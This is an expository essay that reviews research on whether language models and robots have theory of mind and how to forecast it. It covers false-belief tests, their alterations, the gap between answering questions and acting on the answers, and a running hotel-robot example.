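Theory of mind in humans may result from many social skills working together, as Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude. In a survey of 40 brain studies, two areas formed a core, several others were active in over half of the tasks, and many more were active in about 20% to 40% of them. This evidence is suggestive at best, but it weakens the argument that AI systems should have a theory-of-mind module because humans have one. Robot designers often add a separate component that tracks people's beliefs and intentions, and treat it as the whole of theory of mind. Even if theory of mind combines many skills, a forecast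 could still be about it, just as it is sensible to ask when a child will be able to read a newspaper, although reading takes vision, memory and language.

They also reject the idea that every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind, because people mostly follow scripts. In simulations of a negotiation game called Coloured Trails, the benefit of reasoning about what the other player thinks declined after three levels of nesting. A program that learned only statistical patterns from human games did about as well as one that modelled the other player explicitly. Such a program would not help a guest who has lost her key, so a machine can match people on one social task without being able to do others.

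It is less clear whether someone following a script is using theory of mind. Gabbatore, Bosco and Tirassa (2024), in *What are they all doing in that restaurant?*, distinguish reasoning about a particular mental state, which people do now and then, from seeing people as having minds, which they do all the time. They compare this to colour vision, since we rarely think about the colours in a street but still see them. A robot that usually follows scripts could have theory of mind in the first sense, but the second would require it to see people as having minds more continuously, and nobody has proposed a threshold for that.

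Theory of mind varies with whose mind is being read, and people read those who resemble them more accurately. On one account, known as the double empathy problem, autistic people understand each other fairly well, as do non-autistic people, and the difficulty arises between the two groups. People also answer false-belief questions faster and more accurately when the characters and objects in the story come from their own culture. A hotel robot may have more trouble reading its guests, because it resembles them even less than they resemble each other.

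Van der Meulen and colleagues dispute that current systems have theory of mind. Language models pass standard tests, but their scores have dropped when researchers altered the tests. Children's scores also correlate with other signs of social development, and nobody has established such a connection for language models.

### Which people, and in what situation?

People who build AI products want theory of mind to do different things from one moment to the next. For *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held 13 two-hour online design sessions with 26 practitioners in the United States, each pairing a person with an engineering background and a person from design. The researchers had drafted 127 situations in which an AI product misreads or ignores a user's state of mind, then narrowed them to six. Each pair learned a standard definition of theory of mind, designed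 features to fix one of the six situations, and discussed how realistic their ideas were.

Based on the designs and transcripts, Wang and colleagues recommended that AI with theory of mind should take account of the social setting, track changes in people's mental states, and adjust to differences between individuals. In the hotel, a guest standing still in the corridor at noon may be reading a message, while at midnight she may be locked out. If she then starts walking, the robot needs to revise its guess. Another guest might stand there every night because he likes the view.

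The study shows why a single score on a fixed set of stories wouldn't reliably indicate whether a product like the ones the practitioners imagined works. It can't show how the ability is structured or how soon it will exist, because the practitioners were imagining future products in a short session.

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, go further and argue that social robotics researchers should abandon the concept. They reviewed existing criticisms of theory of mind, sorted twelve representative robotics papers by the researchers' reasons for wanting it, and noted the source of each paper's definition. The goal was better collaboration with people in half of the papers and some form of social intelligence in the other half. They found that robotics researchers rarely question whether theory of mind is an established part of the human mind.

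Their main objection is that psychologists defined the normal mind reader by contrast with autistic children, whom they described as lacking theory of mind, and then used the resulting tests to confirm that lack. They add that when autistic people improve on false-belief tasks, parents and teachers do not rate them as better adjusted socially. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, from CRAE, an autism research centre in London, describes a related problem with scoring. Many tests count the majority opinion as the right answer. For example, most people would say that a crying actor is portraying sadness, though he probably isn't feeling it. The characters are also strangers, so the tests don't measure how well people use what they know about a particular person.

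The charge of circularity is overstated. Premack and Woodruff defined theory of mind for a study of a chimpanzee, and Wimmer and Perner published their false-belief task two years before the well-known study of autistic children. Dropping the term would not solve the practical problem, since the robot would still have to work out that the guest is wrong about her key.

But the criticism does expose a loophole in forecasts. Suppose a robot must respond correctly in 90 out of 100 staged incidents, and eight of the 100 involve autistic guests. The robot could misread all eight and still pass. A forecast about general theory of mind therefore needs a minimum score for each group of people as well as an overall one.

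### Intelligence has parts too

Intelligence also has many parts, and people still make useful forecasts about it, but the comparison is only partly reassuring because intelligence tests agree with each other better than theory-of-mind tests do. Navarro Garcia and Conway (2021), in *Weak Psychometric Properties in Theory of Mind Tasks*, compared theory-of-mind tasks with tests of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. The theory-of-mind tasks did not form a coherent group and largely overlapped with other cognitive abilities. No single theory-of-mind test can stand in for the rest, whereas a few intelligence tests can do so reasonably well, at least in people.

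However, theory of mind doesn't have to be one ability for someone to forecast it. One can predict when a decathlete will pass 8,000 points without believing that running, jumping and throwing are one ability, because the rules list the events and set how results are converted to points. A forecaster can do the same for theory of mind by naming a set of skills and a threshold. This answers the claim that no date is possible, but a date is close to meaningless until the forecaster has chosen the skills.

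Brooks tries to specify a set of skills by referring to a six-year-old. This works for children, because a child who can do some of the things typical of six-year-olds can usually do most of the others. But a machine might follow nested beliefs in a story and still miss what any toddler would notice, so a forecast that uses an age as the standard for machines also needs to list the skills it means.

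The probability also depends on how closely the skills are related. Suppose a bundle contains three skills and each has a 50% chance of existing by 2035. If they always arrive together, the chance of having all three by then is 50%. If they arrive independently, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The true figure is probably in between, since better language software or better cameras would help with several skills at once. A forecaster who wrongly treats theory of mind as one ability will be too confident that all three skills will exist by 2035.

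### Three thresholds for the hotel robot

A forecaster might consider four skills separately and estimate the year by which a robot has even odds of having each one. She gives 2028 for watching a guest and saying what the guest wants and believes, 2033 for choosing and carrying out a helpful response, 2037 for noticing without instruction that someone needs help, and 2044 for coping with unfamiliar kinds of guests in unfamiliar buildings. These dates are invented, and only the arithmetic matters.

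| Threshold | What the robot must do | Skills required | Her date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | In a hotel it knows, correctly answer 90 of 100 questions about what guests in staged incidents want or believe | Saying what a guest wants and believes | 2028 |
| Helping | In the same hotel, with instructions to help a particular guest and no remote operator, respond correctly in 90 of 100 incidents | The above, and responding | 2033 or later |
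| General | In hotels new to it, while delivering towels, respond correctly in 90% of incidents for every group of guests | All four | 2044 or later |

The last two dates are marked "or later" because the robot needs several skills at once. The chance that it has them all by a given year can't be higher than the chance that it has the slowest one to arrive, and will be lower unless the others are sure to have arrived by then.

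If a guest is searching the wrong drawer for her key, a robot at the first threshold can tell the manager where she thinks the key is. A robot at the second will help her if the manager has sent it. A robot at the third will interrupt its towel deliveries to help her without being sent, even if she speaks another language and avoids looking at it.

The forecaster's dates are at least sixteen years apart, even though she has not changed her mind about the technology. If she published the first date and a colleague who agreed with her about every skill published the last, both under the heading "theory of mind", they would look like an optimist and a pessimist.

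## Do language models already pass the tests, and does passing settle the matter?

In the forecaster's invented dates, a robot could say what a guest wants and believes by 2028, years before it could do much with that knowledge. Some researchers think language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already had this ability in 2023. They mean explicit theory of mind, which can be tested with direct questions. The better models now answer nearly every classic question of this kind correctly, but researchers have argued since the first good result about how much such results prove.

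### Kosinski's forty stories

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski proposed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks by hand, so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data.

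Some of the tasks were modeled on the Sally-Anne test. In the rest, a character found a closed container with the wrong label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model had to say what the character thought was inside. To get credit for a task, a model also had to correctly answer questions about matched stories in which the character was not mistaken. In the version Kosinski published in 2024, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, solved 20% of the tasks. Its successor, GPT-4, solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds solve.

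Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tests did not measure it. Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist, was the first to criticize this conclusion, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) calls it controversial.

### The see-through bag

Ullman changed the popcorn story by making the bag transparent. The bag is still labelled "chocolate", but Sam, who finds it, can now see the popcorn, so the label should not fool her. GPT-3.5 had answered the original story correctly, but in the new version it still predicted that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. Ullman published a series of such failures in 2023, each produced by a small change that removed the character's false belief.

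Shapira and colleagues ran a larger set of stress tests and named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. In one story, a hard drive holds audio files but is labeled "video files". A new engineer finds it, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and to ignore the label. She then reads the label. The right answer is that she expects audio. Models that did well on ordinary stories failed on altered ones like this, and the researchers concluded that the models were relying on shallow rules of thumb.

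### Comparisons with adults

Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults rather than children, giving a set of tests to GPT-4, other models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at spotting a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. But its scores rose sharply when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, so its low scores had apparently come from avoiding a definite answer rather than from misreading the situation.

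Street and colleagues (2024) tested language models and adults on beliefs about other beliefs, up to the sixth order. Overall, GPT-4 did about as well as adults, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. GPT-4 did better than adults at the sixth order, but that is less impressive than it sounds because a sixth-order question strains a person's memory as well as her understanding of people, while a model has the whole story available when it answers.

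Hu and colleagues report that when Strachan and colleagues gave some of the altered stories to people, they too did worse than on the originals, though still significantly better than the models. Ullman had called his alterations trivial, assuming that anyone who understood the original story would understand the altered one. People's mistakes don't show that GPT-3.5 understood the stories, but they do mean that one wrong answer about a see-through bag doesn't prove a lack of theory of mind.

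### Do the alterations still work?

Language models mostly do not pass the tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's alterations, because his wording might have been in newer models' training data. They used two stories for each of seven kinds of alteration. The newest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. They tested mostly "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and tested Claude with this feature on and off. A correct answer with a correct explanation earned one point, and a near miss earned half a point.

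| Model | Ten stories with other alterations | Four stories with the object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The models answered most of the misleading-label stories, such as Ullman's bag, correctly. They failed on two variations of Sally-Anne, one in which the object ends up in a transparent container and one in which it ends up on something rather than in it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes home he can see the flower, but Claude classified the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would look on the chest.

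The equivalent in the hotel would be the cleaner leaving the key on top of the bedside table. A guest who walks in and sees the key there has no false belief, but a model that answered as Claude did would answer that she thinks it is still in the desk.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these alterations are trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. That is plausible for the flower but less convincing for Ullman's original bag, since his text states outright that one can see what is inside. A simpler explanation is that the models matched the stories to a common plot and gave its usual answer. The models' answers are also somewhat defensible, because a person might well glance at the chest first out of habit, and de Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people.

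They also argue that reasoning made the models steadier without giving them a new ability. Without reasoning, Claude said that a man who had put toys in a box and written "nike shoes" on it himself would believe that it held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. On this view, Ullman's alterations exposed poor performance rather than a lack of competence. But the correction is weak evidence for this view, because Claude took the question as a hint that it was wrong and began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question its answer.

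OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5. They may pass the remaining four stories, because with so few items a small improvement would be enough.

### Forty-six tasks

The classic tests cover a narrow range of mental states. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled *CogToM*, a set of 46 tasks, mostly adapted from psychology, that cover emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. The set has 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models, the earliest from July 2023, and asked each question five times with the four options in different orders.

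The best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model Qwen3-Max, averaged over 80%. Meta's Llama 2 models, from 2023, scored between 45% and 55%. Most models did very well on emotions, desires and non-literal language. On the older tasks, accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

The results were much worse for questions about what someone else can see, with a median score of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score below chance usually means that the answers are biased towards a particular mistake, as when three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate really is. GPT-5.1 also scored only 62% on a task about whether a person who has not seen something knows about it, but 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children learn to understand later.

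There are good reasons not to treat the 80% as a measure of how close models are to people. Tong and colleagues told the models to answer with only a letter, without reasoning, and de Haan and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers some models' scores considerably. GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions and provisional answers for most of the tasks it was later tested on, though people checked and corrected these drafts.

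The human comparison is how often two trained graduate students chose the same answer when checking the draft questions. They nearly always agreed on many tasks, but only 72% of the time on second-order false beliefs. The researchers then revised or discarded the problem questions, but no separate group of people took the finished test. So nobody knows what an ordinary adult would score, and it may be well below 100%.

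### A 2023 model that keeps up

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 11,117 English questions from nine existing test sets, including part of CogToM. The paper mainly studies a different type of program, which picks from a list of options without writing text, but it includes ordinary language models for comparison. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, averaged 70.9%, slightly below the 71.6% averaged by a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

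This is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement in CogToM. The newer model was clearly ahead on only a few sets, such as one on higher-order beliefs, where it scored 64.9% against 55.8%. This may be partly because the models could return only the label of an option, which would hide whatever the newer one gains by reasoning. Some of the remaining questions may also be faulty, like the 50 that Chung and colleagues removed from one set because the stories left out an event that the official answer depended on.

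Three years of development added something, but the average score across these sets would be a poor basis for resolving a forecast. That score barely differs between a model that failed Ullman's plastic-bag test and one released three years later.

### When the test is in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes decades of papers about Sally, Anne and mislabelled boxes, so a model might repeat an answer without working it out. This problem, called contamination, is the most obvious reason to distrust a high score on a published test. *Understanding Large Language Models* raises this concern about Strachan and colleagues' results, since GPT-4 had probably seen the tests they reused.

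Hu and colleagues worry about a more specific version of this problem, which they call "training away". A company might notice that its model fails the see-through bag story and train the model on that story until it passes. They compare this with a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing answer, so it gets more problems right without ever learning to multiply. Outsiders can't easily detect this in models that companies update privately, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that are openly available and no longer change.

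De Haan and colleagues used new stories, so memorising Ullman's would not have helped a model. It might still have learned from his paper to check whether a character can see what is in front of her. But if it applies that check correctly in stories about other people and objects, it has learned something real about beliefs, and it hardly matters that it learned this from a paper.

The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 78.1% on the CogToM questions that Chung and colleagues used. It cannot have memorised those questions, because CogToM appeared more than two years after the model did. It could still have benefited from the older psychology tests behind them, so the result rules out only the most direct form of contamination.

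### Shortcuts in the wording

A model can guess the right answer even when it has never seen the story. Hu and colleagues imagine one in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the rooms would expose this shortcut, because a model using it would still predict the kitchen, even though Anne left the fork in the bedroom.

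Another shortcut is to assume that the character in such a story is always mistaken. In a fair test, she should be right in half of the stories. A model using this shortcut would then get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong, scoring 50% overall. In results that de Haan and colleagues collected from earlier work, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came close to this pattern. On a reworded set of Sally-Anne-like stories, it got 100% of the false-belief questions right and 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency, getting 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones.

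On false-belief questions alone, o1-preview would look perfect and GPT-4o would look worse than a five-year-old, though their overall averages, 68% and 59.5%, are not far apart. Kosinski's matched stories guard against models that pass by always assuming the character has a false belief. GPT-4's 75% on them is therefore better evidence than many higher scores on tests without such controls.

Wording can also mislead a model into failing. The hard-drive story says that "confusingly" the label does not match the contents, which leads the reader to expect a confused engineer. A child watching puppets can ignore an irrelevant label, but a reader assumes that the writer had a reason to mention it. Hu and colleagues suspect that models are especially prone to this because companies train them to be cooperative and to find a point in whatever a user writes.

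### From children to models

Psychologists accept a short test as evidence of a broad ability in children because they know that a four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test has not read about it and can usually do other things that nobody tested.

CogToM gives some evidence that a language model's success on a harder theory-of-mind task does not imply success on an easier one. If a child can tell that a boy is smiling to hide his disappointment, we can safely assume she also knows that people who haven't looked in a box may not know what is in it. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on the first kind of task but 62% on the second, which is easier.

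Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to illustrate the problem. In this test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of an animal or a child, and one that touches its own forehead after seeing its reflection is usually taken to have recognised itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes by touching its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, but it would be silly to conclude either that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

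The example also answers Kosinski's dilemma, because it shows that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and not for another. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the dilemma as either accepting the tests, and with them the models' theory of mind, or rejecting the models' success and perhaps discarding the tests. The example doesn't establish that language models are like the robot, though. The robot's engineer wrote a rule for that one test, whereas GPT-4 solved new stories without anyone writing rules about beliefs. Someone who thinks GPT-4 used a trick should be able to say what the trick is and show that GPT-4 fails where the trick would.

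### Can a standard that keeps rising ever be met?

Defenders of the models fairly complain that sceptics keep moving to harder tests. In 2023, sceptics pointed to stories about a see-through bag. Models now handle most stories of that kind, and sceptics point to transparent containers in Sally-Anne, to perception tasks, or to the difference between answering questions and acting on the answers. If every success leads to a harder test, sceptics will never credit models with theory of mind, whatever the models can do. Nobody judges children this way or decides that a six-year-old lacks theory of mind because she fails a sixth-order question.

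Hu and colleagues only partly agree, although Ullman is one of them. They compare the field to a game of "Whac-a-Model", in which researchers keep devising new tests for new models. They also warn that as tests get harder, they increasingly measure things other than theory of mind, such as memory for long stories, knowledge of unusual words or a grasp of physics. If a model fails because it doesn't know what "transparent" means, the failure doesn't show that it misunderstands people.

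Still, some new tests are legitimate. The see-through bag adds no new requirement, because anyone who claims to know why Sam was wrong in the first story must accept that she would be right if she could see inside. Testing whether a model can follow twelve characters through forty pages adds a requirement that the first story didn't have. A rough rule would be to accept a new test if people pass it easily and both sides would have agreed, before any model took it, that it measures the same ability. By this rule, the alterations with the flower are doubtful until someone tries them on people.

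Researchers other than sceptics have also raised the standard. Winnie Street, who led the 2024 study that found adult-level scores, co-wrote *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Sally-Anne* says that models can game tests of the Sally-Anne type through exposure to similar tasks in training. The team replaced the questions with a coordination game.

### What evidence would decide between them

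The two sides predict different results for kinds of alteration that nobody has yet invented. If models rely on familiar plots, the latest model should do about as badly on each new kind as GPT-3.5 did on Ullman's. If they have theory of mind, new kinds should cause fewer and fewer errors, and the remaining errors should be ones that people also make. De Haan and colleagues' results somewhat favour the defenders, but their new stories were built on old principles. CogToM's new tasks are closer to what is needed, and models did noticeably worse on them than on the old tasks, though they were not allowed to reason.

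In a better test, an independent group would write several hundred stories, half about characters whose beliefs are true, and keep them private. It would give them first to a few hundred adults and then to a model that its maker can no longer change, with reasoning switched on. Before the test, defenders and sceptics would each say what result would change their minds, or admit that none would.

Even if a model scored perfectly, researchers could still disagree about whether it has a theory of mind. Hu and colleagues think the term should mean matching the computation that produces people's answers, not just the answers themselves. They would look for a general procedure, such as inferring beliefs and desires from actions by assuming that people act sensibly, and test whether it carries over from one type of situation to another.

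Perfect answers can be a sign that a model uses a different procedure from people. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom on the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know where an object is to let that knowledge influence their guess about where someone else will look. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o gave that place 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. GPT-5 better predicts what an ideally consistent character would do, but it doesn't show the bias that the experiment was designed to detect in people.

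The first standard seems right for a forecast about hotel robots. A guest who wants her key does not care whether the robot infers beliefs the way she does, as long as its answers stay correct in unfamiliar cases. How the robot computes its answers matters mainly because knowing this helps us predict whether they will stay correct in those cases.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied choices in games to try to infer the computation behind them. The games test applied rather than explicit theory of mind, but the method is relevant to how a model arrives at its answers. They compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from the DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash families, tested between August and October 2025.

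In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's habits and took into account what the player expected it to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.545 a round, not significantly different from GPT-5's 0.533. Without special instructions, DeepSeek averaged 0.359 and shirked nearly every time, however often the employer caught it.

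The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned at different depths. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. But the conditions favoured the models, which could see a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds.

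Sohail and colleagues then compared several mathematical descriptions of how a player might decide. In the employee game, the description that best fitted both people and GPT-5 was that the player considers how her own moves affect what the employer expects. But when the researchers simulated players who followed this description, the simulations matched people more closely than GPT-5. Real people changed their move in 46% of rounds and simulated people in 48%. GPT-5 changed its move in 53% of rounds and its simulated version in 43%, so the description leaves out part of what GPT-5 was doing.

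A model can also do well in a game while predicting the other player badly. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents a round, even though its predictions were right less than half the time, which is worse than a coin flip.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. In 2023 Jamali and colleagues found that these states carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. This finding doesn't settle the matter, because a model can carry information it never uses, and Hu and colleagues caution that researchers still have to decide what would count as representing a belief. In a stronger experiment, researchers would find the internal state that corresponds to "the guest thinks her key is in the desk" and change it to "by the bed" without changing the story. If the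 model then predicted that she would walk to the bed, and the same intervention worked in stories about other people and objects, it would be very hard to argue that the model was only repeating a familiar plot.

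## Do models use what they infer about people when they act?

A model can correctly answer a question about someone's beliefs and then fail to use that answer when it predicts what that person will do or chooses its own action. This obstacle comes up more often than any other in recent papers.

Suppose Mary takes a sealed can of crisps off a supermarket shelf and walks to the till. The crisps inside have gone mouldy. Anyone who realises that Mary can't know about the mould will expect her to pay and won't blame her for it. Language models often say that she doesn't know, then predict that she will report the mould.

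This is the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind. If the gap is permanent, good scores on question-and-answer tests are little use for predicting when a robot could help a hotel guest. If it is closing, those scores may be an early sign of that ability.

### Where the distinction comes from

Mary's story is from SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone doesn't know something important. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to use common sense to work out that Mary can't look inside the can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

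*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that the leading models of the time scored above 95% on what Mary knew, below 50% on what she would do, and below 25% on whether her action was reasonable. Scores that far below 50% suggest that the models were judging Mary as if she could see the mould. The question about reasonableness is a little unfair, since someone could say that buying mouldy crisps is never reasonable, whatever the buyer knows. The question about what she would do doesn't have this ambiguity.

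Also in 2024, Matthew Riemer and colleagues published a position paper, *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*. As Rocca and colleagues describe it, the paper separates "literal" theory of mind, which is tracking or predicting other people's mental states and behaviour, from "functional" theory of mind, which is using those inferences to make sensible decisions of one's own. Predicting that Mary will pay counts as applied theory of mind in SimpleToM, but Riemer and colleagues would call it literal. A model could therefore close the gap on SimpleToM without ever choosing an action.

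Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, objected to testing theory of mind by asking questions at all. A listener who is asked "Where will Sally look?" can already tell that Sally's view of things matters. In one of their examples, an AI shopping assistant sees its user buy something indulgent. If she is celebrating a promotion, a remark about her budget would spoil the moment, but if she has forgotten her budget, silence could leave her overdrawn. The assistant has to consider what she is thinking without being asked.

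Gurney and colleagues also count a system's design and training as prompts. A network trained only to predict another agent's next move has, in effect, already been prompted to do so. By this strict standard, a hotel robot programmed to look out for confused guests would not have spontaneous theory of mind, however well it did the job. The paper's argument is conceptual rather than experimental. Gurney and colleagues also concede that psychologists have no widely accepted test for spontaneous theory of mind even in people. In a well-known study, the time 15-month-old babies spent looking at an actor suggested that they were keeping track of her false belief, but attempts to repeat the result have often failed.

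### Reminding a model of its own answer

In an October 2026 study, Saxena and colleagues tested whether models lack the ability to apply what they infer about people or have the ability but don't use it. They ran three fairly small models on SimpleToM, with and without a reminder. The reminder, placed above the next question, was the model's own earlier answer about what the character knew, so it added no new information.

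| Model | What she knows | What she will do | What she will do, with reminder | Was it reasonable? | Was it reasonable, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

The reminder more than doubled Llama's score on what the character would do. Gu and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4o, whose score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. So part of the gap comes from models failing to use an answer they already have. But even with the reminder, Llama got more than a third of these predictions wrong, so part of the gap remains.

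Other kinds of help had mixed results. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a similar question with its correct answer, its score on predictions rose to 66.0%, but its score on judging reasonableness fell to 14.0%. Llama seems to have picked up a new answering habit more than a better grasp of Mary's position. Saxena and colleagues also adjusted a small part of each model's weights on a solved example just before each question. Combined with the reminder, this raised overall scores by 1.3 to 5.5 points.

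Telling the models to think step by step hardly helped. Llama's prediction score rose by about four points, GPT-oss's rose by two, and Qwen's fell by four. But this was a weak test of longer reasoning, because the researchers took the answer the model gave the highest probability, apparently without letting it write out any steps first. The study also provides little evidence about newer models. The largest of the three made the best predictions and by far the worst judgements, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the most capable systems.

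The size of the gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the explicit and applied scores were never more than 8.5 points apart, because the models did badly on both kinds of question. A small gap therefore doesn't always mean that models are good at using what they infer.

### Giving someone a false belief

In June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues reversed the Sally-Anne task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The model has to give a character a particular belief without talking to her, rather than say what she believes. Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria,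 and then move the laptop to reception.

The researchers set 600 tasks, of which 440 involved at least one false belief. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story where the goal had already been achieved and answered a question about each part of it. To pass, the model had to answer every question correctly. Forty people did the acting version by dragging characters and objects around a screen.

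| False-belief tasks | Passed by acting | Passed by answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

The four large models' ranking at acting was the exact reverse of their ranking at answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of all the models at answering but the worst of these four at acting.

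GPT-5 had no significant gap between acting and answering, which is the best evidence that the gap can close. But newer models don't necessarily close it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out seven weeks later and still had a gap of 33 points. Slater and colleagues suggest that companies increasingly train models to act as agents, which may make tasks in this format easier for the models. They gave every model the same allowance for reasoning at each step, so the experiment doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped Claude or Gemini.

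GPT-5's success at acting in a task was only weakly related to its success at answering questions about that task. It passed 74 tasks by acting but failed the questions about them, close to the 81 or so such cases expected if the two scores were unrelated. So GPT-5 often succeeded in giving a character a belief in a situation where it could not correctly answer questions about what the characters believed. Developers therefore can't rely on questioning a robot to learn whether it will act well, even when its average scores for answering and acting match.

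GPT-5's lead over people is less impressive than it looks. The participants were online workers who had one attempt at each task in an unfamiliar game, although they had first passed two easy practice tasks. People's success also varied less than GPT-5's when the researchers set the same goals in five places, including a hotel and a wedding reception. For a general theory of mind, that consistency matters as much as average success.

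### Choosing the same word

In Rocca and colleagues' coordination game, from July 2026, each player makes only one move. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "stitches", which suits both jobs. If the tailor knows the surgeon's profession but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, both should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either job. In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice like this, which people settle on because each expects the other to.

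Fourteen models played 90 games each. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in roughly 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew. With that prompt, they still succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games.

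Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better, making the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations, whatever the prompt. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless the prompt included an instruction to think about the other player. As with the SimpleToM reminder, the model could do the reasoning but did not reliably start it unprompted. When weaker models were asked to reason about the other player, their reasoning often contradicted information in the prompt.

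Models most often went wrong by crediting the other player with knowledge it didn't have, or by assuming that a word from their own profession would be obvious to everyone. Rocca and colleagues also found many failed games in which a model had correctly tracked what both players knew. They take this as a failure to turn correct inferences into action. But some of those models may have chosen well and lost only because their partner picked a different word.

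Gemini's near-perfect score should also be read with some caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the ten scenarios, so they drew on its own associations between words and professions, and its partner was a copy of itself. No people played the game, and a real tailor and surgeon might not settle on "bicycle" either.

### Inferring a belief and using it

In Mary's story, it is easy to work out what she knows. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) studied a game in which the opponent's belief is hard to work out but easy to use. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places, played over many rounds. The seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider; otherwise the hider wins. The model played against programs, some of which formed beliefs about its next move and revised them after every round. The researchers could read those beliefs directly from the program,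 which nobody can do with a person.

GPT-5.4, a newer model than the GPT-5 that Slater and colleagues tested, read records of earlier rounds and estimated what the opponent expected. Its average squared error was more than twice that of answering "50%" every time. In a separate test of 54 decisions, when GPT-5.4 received the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate, it chose the best available move 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%.

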